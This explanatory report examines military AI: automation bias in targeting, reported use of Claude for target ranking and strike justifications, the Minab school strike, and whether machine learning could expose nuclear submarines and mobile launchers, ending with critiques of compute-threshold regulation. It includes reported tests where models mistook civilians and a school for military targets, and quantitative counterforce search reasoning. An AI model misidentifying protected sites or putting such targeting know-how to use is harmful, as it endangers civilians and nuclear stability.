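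The participants were students, but experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group classified about 82% and 46% correctly.

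*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to the military one. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Training may therefore help, although an introductory course could increase over-reliance. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger and had no commander waiting for an answer.

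None of these experiments tested officers approving strikes, so they can't show how often such officers accept a wrong target. The radiologists had the scan in front of them, whereas +972's sources said the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a Lavender recommendation. An officer who doesn't examine it has much less basis for disagreeing.

### Text models in the chain

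Unlike vision models that label trucks, text models can read an intelligence report and answer a commander's question. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that text models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The models can also identify patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models.

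Maven's text model has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir arranged in November 2024 to offer it on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive said Claude was extensively deployed for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

Two days after that statement, the war with Iran began. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says Central Command probably accessed Claude through Palantir's platforms. Military Times reports that Claude also ranked targets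 by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

The public record does not show which targets Claude ranked, or how often officers changed the order. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the model, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on its military use. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October.

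When software drafts a justification for a target, its errors may be harder to catch. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on tasks such as law-school admission questions, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A written argument that a building is a lawful target could have the same effect on a tired lawyer, although nobody has published a test of this.

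Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, has tested general-purpose models on targeting tasks. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that, in simulated scenarios, models from eight companies regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets. Many also marked a school in the Iranian city of Minab as a military objective, using satellite images from as recently as 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so more often than any other model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the test covers image recognition, not the model's part in any real operation. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models available in February, so the results can't explain what happened in the war. They are still a good reason not to let a general-purpose model make the final identification.

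Text models do seem to help with other parts of the work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests such as locating people from fragmentary information. On some tasks, the models could do work that previously required scarce, highly trained experts. They should therefore be most useful to a force or armed group with few analysts.

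### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated the school from the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

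The Pentagon investigated the Iran school strike but had not released its report by mid-October 2026. Officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The findings are known only from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike.

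The basic error behind the Minab school strike was outdated data. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The newspaper notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

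The faster process then left fewer chances to correct the mistake. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

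Accounts differ on the software's part in the error. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

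Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different system from Maven, or if some staff never saw them. If staff assumed the data were sound because they saw no warning, they made the error of omission that Skitka and colleagues measured. If they saw warnings and dismissed them, the problem was pressure to finish the list, and more accurate software would not have fixed it.

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blame people instead of AI because people had entered the old data. The error did start there, but it would have been easier to catch if staff had had hours to prepare the list. CSIS describes Maven as speeding up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the Minab strike is strong evidence that this is not always true.

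### Could the same software protect civilians?

Supporters of decision-support systems argue that they can reduce civilian harm. Software can compare every proposed target with maps of hospitals, clinics, schools and shelters, a check that a tired analyst may forget. It can mark intelligence that nobody has checked for years, and flag a playground that has appeared beside a supposed barracks. It can also free analysts from gathering data, giving them more time for the precautions that the law requires before an attack.

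The warnings reported by CNN are consistent with the first part of this argument, because following them might have saved the school. After the attack, Palantir also added tools to Maven that search the intelligence again for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already identified some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it's impossible to tell how well the tools work without knowing how many targets they checked or how many errors they missed.

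Software that can only remove targets from a list is safer than software that adds them. If the removal software wrongly flags a barracks as a school, staff lose a few minutes checking. It can still do harm if staff stop looking for schools themselves because the software flagged none. The results from Vals suggest that current general-purpose models would miss some protected sites, even with recent imagery.

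The argument about time depends on what commanders do with the time saved. They could check the same number of targets more thoroughly, or they could strike more targets. Commanders struck over 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran.

Software that lowers the error rate may still lead to more wrong strikes if it also increases the number of strikes. An air force that strikes 100 targets a day and is wrong about 2% of them hits two wrong targets. If software halves the error rate and raises the number of strikes to 1,000, it hits ten. If the list of targets were fixed, the extra strikes would replace later ones, and the war would end sooner with fewer errors in total. But faster software also makes it practical to strike targets that nobody would have had time to prepare before. Abraham's sources describe this happening in Gaza, where the army listed large numbers of low-ranking people for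 attack.

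## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Software that searches imagery and sound recordings could help an attacker find nuclear weapons as well as ordinary targets, but it would have to find nearly all of the nuclear weapons. An attacker that misses some ordinary targets can send aircraft back the next day, while one that misses a few of a rival's nuclear missiles can lose several cities within the hour.

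### Why some nuclear weapons have to stay hidden

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A country that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would have much less reason to hold back. Nuclear powers therefore try to keep a second-strike force of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Strategists call an attack on those weapons a counterforce strike.

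The best-known case that such strikes are becoming feasible is *The New Era of Counterforce*, by the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017). Their policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center), lists three ways to protect a nuclear force: hardening it in silos and bunkers, hiding it, and having many weapons. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. Aiming two of today's warheads at each of 200 silos would leave about two silos standing, if the misses were independent of each other. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so nuclear forces now depend more on hiding.

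To hide its nuclear weapons, Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has no such trucks because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its roads.

### How far a launcher can drive

A mobile launcher waits under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, and moves when its crew thinks nobody is watching. Suppose that a satellite photographs one on the road and that it can then drive at 40 km/h in any direction. After a time t, it can be anywhere in a circle:

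area = π × (40 km/h × t)²

| Time since the last sighting | Distance it can drive | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| 48 minutes | 32 km | 3,200 km² |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 km² |
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,000 km² |

Doubling the time since a mobile missile was last seen quadruples the area it could be in, so frequent satellite passes help a great deal. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), two French satellites of the 1980s and 1990s could photograph a given place once a day, and each cost $200 million to build. The American company Planet has 21 satellites that cost less than $5 million each and together pass over a place six times a day on average, and it plans up to 30 passes a day. Six evenly spaced passes leave gaps of four hours, and 30 leave gaps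 of 48 minutes. These satellites' cameras need daylight and clear skies, but radar satellites can also see at night and through cloud.

The circle overstates the area because a launcher cannot drive everywhere. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), a history of how American intelligence hunted Soviet missiles, notes that the Soviet SS-25 missile and its truck weighed more than 100 tons and could use only certain roads.

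The launcher also keeps moving after the satellite has passed. Someone has to find it in the picture, a commander has to decide to attack, and a missile has to receive new coordinates and fly there. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis that found new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten American missiles to just under 12 minutes. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia.

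Machine learning mainly shortens the search through the pictures. If analysts took two hours to search them, the launcher would have 162 minutes to move, including the time for retargeting and flight, and could be anywhere in an area of about 37,000 square kilometres. Software that searched them in one minute would cut the area to about 2,600. Even faster software would hardly help, because the launcher could move anywhere within about 2,500 square kilometres during retargeting and flight alone.

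An attacker could reduce this further by firing from closer range. In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (2018), the physicist Frank von Hippel puts the flight time from the sea off Norway to Moscow at about ten minutes.

In most unclassified models, the attacker then covers the whole area with nuclear warheads. If one warhead could destroy launchers across 50 square kilometres, an invented but plausible figure, covering 140 square kilometres would take three warheads and covering 2,500 would take 50. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take 300 or 5,000 warheads, and 5,000 is far more than any country keeps ready to fire.

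### Why finding most launchers is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker finds each one with probability 0.9. On average, ten go undetected. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all 100 is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 3 in 100,000.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Launchers missed, on average | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
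| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one launcher. Missing a submarine would be worse, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

Real errors would be correlated. If a detector fails on a new kind of netting, it may miss every launcher under that netting. In the extreme case, software with a 90% chance of finding each launcher would find all of them nine times in ten and none of them the other time. The chance of complete success is then much higher than 3 in 100,000, but so is the chance of a catastrophe. The attacker would also struggle to learn beforehand how correlated the errors would be, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire nuclear force.

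It would also need to know how many launchers there were. If the software finds 100 launchers and intelligence agencies believe there are 100, both may have missed the same hidden garrison. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, doubted that a president would simply accept a claim that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate. If an attacker has the same independent 90% chance of finding each of ten launchers, it finds all of them 35% of the time. This supports Lieber and Press's view that poorer nuclear states will struggle to keep their forces secure, while the strongest still can.

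An attacker might also accept some survivors and rely on missile defence to stop them. If ten missiles survived and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that none got through would again be 35%. Winter-Levy expects the defence to do worse against a large salvo, because missiles can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors.

American planners have sometimes aimed for less than total success. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme against Soviet mobile missiles. Its goal, according to an official history quoted by Long and Green, was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of them. That would have weakened Soviet retaliation without preventing it.

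### What earlier hunts achieved

Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles from mobile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition forces observed 42 of the launches, according to the Atlantic Council, but aircraft got close enough to release weapons in only eight cases, and no launcher was confirmed destroyed. The council counts some 2,400 flights over suspected launch sites in western Iraq. Long and Green put the number for the hunt at about 1,500, so the two figures may measure different things.

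Long and Green argue that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war. The crews communicated by landline or courier, which gave American listening posts little to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. The pilots also had to find the launcher itself, while a nuclear strike requires only a rough location.

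The Soviet launchers travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, who probably talked to one another by radio. Satellites could use those signals to locate them within several kilometres, and months of such reports could reveal their favourite sites and routes. Machine learning is well suited to finding such patterns in a large collection of old reports. It would work less well if crews varied their routes and stayed off the radio, but a force that communicates too little may not receive an order to fire.

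The United States had more public success with Soviet submarines. Sound moves quickly in warm surface water, slows as the water cools with depth and speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, so sound there can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The US Navy used this layer for SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that showed roughly where a submarine was. An American submarine could then follow it, sometimes for the whole time it was on patrol within range of its targets. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

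Geography also helped the US Navy, because early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines with longer-range missiles, which could stay near home in waters too shallow for the deep sound layer. Long and Green report that the US Navy still believed it could track many of them, partly by following them from port. The Soviet response made tracking much harder, but it took years, and Soviet submarines were vulnerable in the meantime.

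### What machine learning could add under water

Seawater blocks almost all radio waves, so radar cannot detect a submerged submarine directly, and only low-frequency sound carries far. Submarines have also become quieter, while the oceans have become noisier, mainly from shipping. Machine learning could help separate a submarine's faint hum from the sounds of ships, weather and whales. It could also combine weak evidence from several kinds of sensor, such as sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and radar satellites that may pick up a slight wake on the surface.

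Better processing can extend the distance at which a sensor detects a submarine. Suppose a patrol area covers 10 million square kilometres, less than 3% of the world's oceans, and an underwater drone can detect a submarine from 5 km away. Each drone covers about 79 square kilometres, so it would take at least 127,000 drones to cover the area. If software doubled the range, about 32,000 would be enough. These ranges are invented, but the area a drone covers always grows with the square of its range, so modest gains in processing could greatly reduce the equipment needed.

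The fleet of underwater drones would still be enormous. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Some would have to operate in waters where the other side could find and disable them.

False alarms would add to the work. If the software checked the same area in squares of 100 square kilometres and wrongly flagged one square in a thousand, each sweep would produce 100 false alarms for perhaps ten real submarines. The submarines' owner could cause more false alarms by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

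Computing cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone in usable form. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes more generally that machine learning works on existing data and is bound by the laws of physics. But nobody outside the navies knows how much usable signal today's sensors miss. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Winter-Levy thinks temporary periods of vulnerability are possible.

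### Could cheaper engineering tip the balance?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices.

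Pimpale's evidence on cost comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22% on administration, and he expects AI to automate much of both. Removing both entirely would make a rocket about two to three times cheaper. Making it ten times cheaper would also require the remaining cost of building and launching to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale argues that the parts would get cheaper, since much of their price also comes from engineering and testing, but he doesn't assume any progress in robotics. A tenfold reduction therefore looks optimistic, though even a threefold cost advantage could matter in an arms race.

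He says the satellites' radar detects submarine wakes only in certain conditions and their lasers need clear weather. He also says the lasers can reach submarines down to 200 metres, but light fades quickly in seawater, so that depth probably requires very clear water. He accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, and that following it continuously would take better underwater drones than today's.

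Crews of mobile launchers can evade detection by hanging netting over roads, building decoy launchers, or driving faster. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald concluded that low-cost countermeasures make satellite radar unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he adds that other scholars underestimate the difficulty of tracking launchers because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly.

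Both sides have difficulty judging how well crews will operate in practice. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a well-trained crew can drive between passes and park under cover when one is due. This gets harder as the gaps between passes shrink, and drones or ground sensors may not follow a predictable schedule. Lieber and Press accept that countermeasures exist but argue that launcher crews have a much harder job than they did a few decades ago. MacDonald, Lieber and Press could all be right if survival depends on how careful the crew is. Long and Green's account of Soviet forces in 1960, whose bombers needed six to eight hours just to load, shows that careless operation does occur.

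Decoys also count against Pimpale's forecast. If 100 launchers drive among 900 convincing copies, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to strike ten times as many vehicles. The launchers' owner also has good reason to hide the copies, which would leave the attacker's software few examples to learn from.

### How little is public

The public debate relies mostly on forecasts, simple models and history, with very few measured error rates. Navies keep recordings of their missile submarines secret, so outside researchers mostly train sonar software on surface ships, which are much louder. Their tests can show that a model distinguishes a ferry from a tanker, but they provide little evidence about whether it could detect a submarine designed to be quiet.

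Satellite images are easier to get than sonar recordings, but the launchers in them are not labelled. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, and that states could train models on pictures of the parades. Models trained on pictures of clean vehicles on an open street would probably be less accurate at finding launchers that are under cover and seen from above.

Critics have challenged Lieber and Press on this lack of measurement. In *Physics and Society*, Rachel Carr and MacDonald, both then at MIT, accepted the argument about missile accuracy but described the part about sensors as a list of trends that all favour the searcher. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. In reply to similar criticism, Lieber and Press had argued that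 American submarines must evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years as well as today's, and that Russian and Chinese submarines face a harder task. That is a reasonable concern about planning, but it does not show that anyone can find an American submarine now.

The lack of public evidence is also weak reassurance. In the 1950s many analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought that Soviet bases were too well hidden to target. Two of their colleagues knew that secret intelligence had already located many of the bases. Censors have removed two full pages on tracking mobile missiles from the official history that Long and Green quote, so outsiders still don't know how well the 1980s effort worked, and the secrecy could equally hide a failure.

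### How fear of exposure changes behaviour

A defender will worry long before its rival has the near-certainty it needs to strike. Software that found 70 out of 100 launchers would be useless for a disarming strike, because the other 30 could retaliate. But a government that suspected its rival had such software would still have to plan for the possibility that the software could find 95, or soon would.

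One answer to better detection is to build more weapons. If a rival has a 90% chance of finding each launcher, increasing the number from 100 to 200 raises the expected survivors from 10 to 20. The rival then faces twice as many missiles and may build more of its own. Von Hippel suggested in 2018 that American missile defence and the fear of a first strike might partly explain China's growing number of long-range missiles. Lieber and Press argue against further cuts to the American arsenal because fewer weapons would give an attacker fewer targets to find.

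A country can also adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This lets it use missiles that would otherwise be destroyed, but its leaders have only minutes to decide, and the sensors can be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and in 1995 Russia mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile launched from a submarine.

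Adding AI to the warning system could make such mistakes more or less likely. Software could resolve conflicting signals faster, giving leaders more time. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that AI would almost certainly have mistaken a 1979 American false alarm for a real attack. Someone had loaded a training tape into a live warning computer, so the data looked just like those from a real attack, and only a person who looked beyond them could tell the alarm was false. The US and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but automation bias could weaken that control.

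Weaker states have the most reason to act early. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a concern that small nuclear powers have incentives to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose the ability to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) concludes that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of rapid escalation. The ability to find a rival's missiles could therefore also make the rival's use of AI more dangerous.

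NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the view of more optimistic strategists, who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is enough to put off an attacker. The table of launchers supports this view for calm, well-informed leaders, but less so in a crisis, when a leader may believe that war is coming anyway and that striking first would at least reduce the damage.

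Restraint is difficult because the same sensors are used in conventional wars. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving its satellites, anti-submarine forces and precise weapons for conventional fighting, whatever it decides about nuclear strategy. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise describes the hunt as spilling over into the nuclear arena. During a conventional war, a navy searching for attack submarines could find submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and the country that owns them might not believe it was an accident.

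Von Hippel proposes that the United States give up launch on warning and promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Removing silo-based missiles would also reduce the danger of false alarms, since nobody would need to launch them early. But a country that did so would depend more on its submarines and any mobile launchers, so it would need to be more confident that they could stay hidden.

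## How these risks differ from those of text models

Governments have written most of their AI safety rules with text models in mind. Many of those rules do not cover software that steers a drone or searches satellite images for missile launchers, because it works so differently. A measure that slows the misuse of one kind of system may not slow the misuse of the other.

### Six points of comparison

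The table compares guidance and targeting software with the case that has dominated the debate, in which a text model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

| | Text model helping a novice | Guidance and targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains first | People with intent but little training | Forces that already have weapons |
| Scarce inputs | Laboratory skill and materials | Labelled battlefield images and realistic tests |
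| Can the model refuse? | Yes, while a company runs it | No |
| How harm grows | Possibly by contagion | With the number of weapons |
| How it spreads | Instantly, if the developer publishes the model | By copying, though copies go out of date |
| What outsiders can see | Large training runs and users' questions | Strikes and wreckage |

Guidance software helps only people who already have a weapon to guide. Armies have been the first to use it, and it helps their least experienced pilots most. Text models raise the fear that an untrained person could do what used to take a specialist, although a controlled trial of laboratory novices found that access to the models had no significant effect on its main measure.

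A person using a text model benefits from computation and data that the developer has already paid for, but lacks practical skill, equipment and materials. A weapon maker, by contrast, can find engineers and chips fairly easily. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality and range of military datasets to be the main limit on how well autonomous weapons work and how widely they spread.

A company that runs a text model on its own servers can train it to decline dangerous requests, filter its answers and close a user's account. A vehicle detector receives only a picture, which doesn't show whether the user is counting traffic or planning an attack. Once someone has copied the detector onto a drone, its developer can't withdraw it. But many text models are also free to download. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that compact models (its term for those with fewer than 30 billion parameters)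 increasingly run on consumer devices, beyond the reach of rules designed for the largest models. Whether a refusal can prevent misuse depends mostly on who runs the model. Even a company's refusal may only cause a delay if its customer has alternatives, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic kept its limits on Claude.

A drone carries one warhead, so doubling the number of hits at the same hit rate takes twice as many drones. A contagious pathogen could spread with no further effort by the attacker. If each infected person infected two others, one case would lead to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection, though immunity and precautions would slow a real outbreak. Software that finds nuclear forces is an exception among military systems, because it could help start a nuclear war that kills as many people as a pandemic.

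Weapons software and text models are both easy to copy, but weapons software has to work with a particular camera and aircraft. CSIS reports that an enemy can replicate a drone's hardware within weeks, but that good encryption makes its software much slower to copy. Some weapons lack this protection, and investigators could read the recognition software in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. Unless the thief can retrain it, a stolen detector also becomes less useful as the other side changes its camouflage, whereas instructions for growing cells stay correct for years.

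Outsiders can notice a data centre being built that is large enough to train a leading text model, and the company running the model can watch for suspicious questions, but both would probably miss someone preparing a pathogen in a small laboratory. With weapons, by contrast, almost nobody can tell that a company is training a small detector, but the strikes happen in public and leave debris.

### What a compute threshold measures

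In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵, according to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025).

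The chip that Shield AI lists for the autonomy software on its V-Bat drone can perform 100 trillion operations a second, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 years.

Training a vehicle detector takes far less computation. Suppose that a detector needs 100 billion operations to process one picture and three times as many to learn from it, and that training shows it ten million pictures, counting repeats. The total is 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 30 million times below the 2023 threshold. In theory, the drone's own chip could perform them in about eight hours. These inputs are rough, but even if the true total were a thousand times higher, it would still be far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover the detector would also cover many phone apps and student projects.

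Regulators chose computation for sensible reasons. They can estimate it before a model exists, when nobody can test what the model does. Very large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which officials can count.

However, the link between computation and ability weakens over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several causes. Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Developers can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which takes much less computation. Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and the threshold does not count that computation. If better methods alone halved the computation needed each year, after seven years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using less than 1% as many.

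### Does policy mistake computation for danger?

Gupta and Reddie named their paper after the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the computation used to train it. They trace this belief to research showing that text models improve fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and computation. Security analysts then pointed out that computation was the input the United States could most easily keep from its rivals, because a few companies make the advanced chips and officials can license their export. The 2023 order made computation a measure of risk. Its stated concerns were biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but the number of operations determined which developers had to report.

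A threshold rule misses dangerous systems below the line and burdens harmless ones above it. Gupta and Reddie argue that it also makes policy unstable. If officials have never specified the harm they want to prevent, they cannot test whether a threshold prevents it, and companies and trading partners can bargain over the threshold as they would over a tariff. Their main example is a January 2025 rule on exports of chips and models. Within four months, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy.

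Their evidence that dangerous systems exist below the line comes partly from Ukraine, where they say the military is deploying small models "at scale". The CSIS study they cite supports the claim about small models but not the claim about scale, since only about one drone in 200 had AI features at the time. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That was a target, though reports from 2026 describe use closer to the scale they claim. Their argument only requires small models to work in weapons, and the Brave1 trial is good evidence that they do.

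Gupta and Reddie's other example is Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin collection of warship images in which the radars and missile launchers of American and allied destroyers are marked. They say it was made to train a model to identify and target those components. In an earlier paper, *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024), they and their co-authors were more cautious. They reported finding the set on a public website in August 2023, probably posted by accident from an account linked to ShanghaiTech University. They could not tell whether it came from a military project, an academic or a student hoping to impress employers.

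The collection has only 608 images, mostly from news sites, military websites and Google Earth. The team trained a standard detector on it, and the detector scored 0.926 out of 1 for average precision on images held back from the same collection. On computer-generated views of one destroyer at sea, as a drone or satellite might see it, the score fell to 0.45. The detector found 26% of the marked components in these views, though 87% of its detections were correct. In views from nearly overhead, it found 18%.

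The team concluded that the model had limited use for real targeting and that no military was likely to field it. Some of the drop may come from the artificial look of the images, but other tests found a similar domain shift in photographs. Zhousidun therefore shows that someone with few resources can begin to build a targeting model without approaching any compute threshold, but not that the model would threaten a warship.

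### A definition based on effects

Gupta and Reddie want to replace the threshold with a definition of AI weaponisation that doesn't depend on how much computation was used in training. A system counts if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict (one that lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one). It also counts if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended. Systems that "materially facilitate" such effects by reducing the skill, time or resources an attacker needs count too.

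A guidance module that passed the Brave1 trial clearly meets every part of the definition. Its makers built it to steer explosives into vehicles, it can do so now, and it reduces the skill an attacker needs. However, no compute threshold would have covered it.

Gupta and Reddie would leave out a crop-monitoring model, for example. It might share a camera and most of its design with a targeting model, but it would need substantial retraining to find military vehicles. They would include a system that an attacker could adapt with few resources.

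A free detector that already recognises cars and people from the air is harder to classify. The public models that Liezenga and colleagues tested did poorly on military footage, so the detector has little immediate capability. Whether an attacker could adapt it cheaply depends on how good the result has to be. The Zhousidun experiment suggests that a few hundred images are enough for a high score on familiar pictures, but not for finding ships or tanks from new angles. The definition sets no performance level at which a system becomes a weapon, so two careful regulators could classify this detector differently. As retraining gets cheaper, the same model could also come to count as a weapon even if nobody changes it.

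The definition's breadth is a bigger practical problem. Gupta and Reddie say the definition can cover software for intelligence analysis and logistics if that software gives a force an asymmetric advantage. That would include the Maven Smart System and perhaps a good program for routing supply trucks. Bondar and Mande of CSIS also want to look beyond the drone to the software that commands it, but they keep the narrower test of whether the software selects and engages targets by itself. Maven would not meet that test while people approve each strike. This test is easier to apply, but it leaves out errors that people approve, as at the Minab school.

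Gupta and Reddie intend to settle such cases by testing what each system can do. The tests would supply the missing numbers if regulators could agree on them.

### Harm that is already happening

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal object to the focus on text models for a different reason. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argue that concern about hypothetical biological, chemical and nuclear misuse has drawn attention away from the surveillance and targeting systems that armed forces already use.

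The concern has reportedly produced two main policies: compute thresholds and limits on publishing the parameters of large models. In 2024, almost no model had crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so the reporting requirement did not cover the large models that armed forces were already adopting. Neither policy applied to narrow models built for one military task. Limits on publication also offer less protection than they appear to, because attackers can recover some of a model's training data, and sometimes imitate the model, just by sending it questions.

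Khlaaf and colleagues argue that personal data is a neglected input to military AI. Commercial developers train large models on text and images about private citizens, and the same information can help a state identify and follow people. They therefore recommend keeping personal data out of commercial training sets and possibly separating military AI from commercial models.

The case for paying attention to present harm is strong. Anonymous Israeli officers have described Lavender's part in killing people in their homes, while there is no comparable record of deaths from a weapon that a text model helped a novice make. The proposed remedy, cleaning up commercial training sets, fits this example less well. As the paper acknowledges, Lavender and Gospel are not large general-purpose models. Lavender reportedly drew on Israel's own surveillance of Gaza, so the remedy would not have stopped it.

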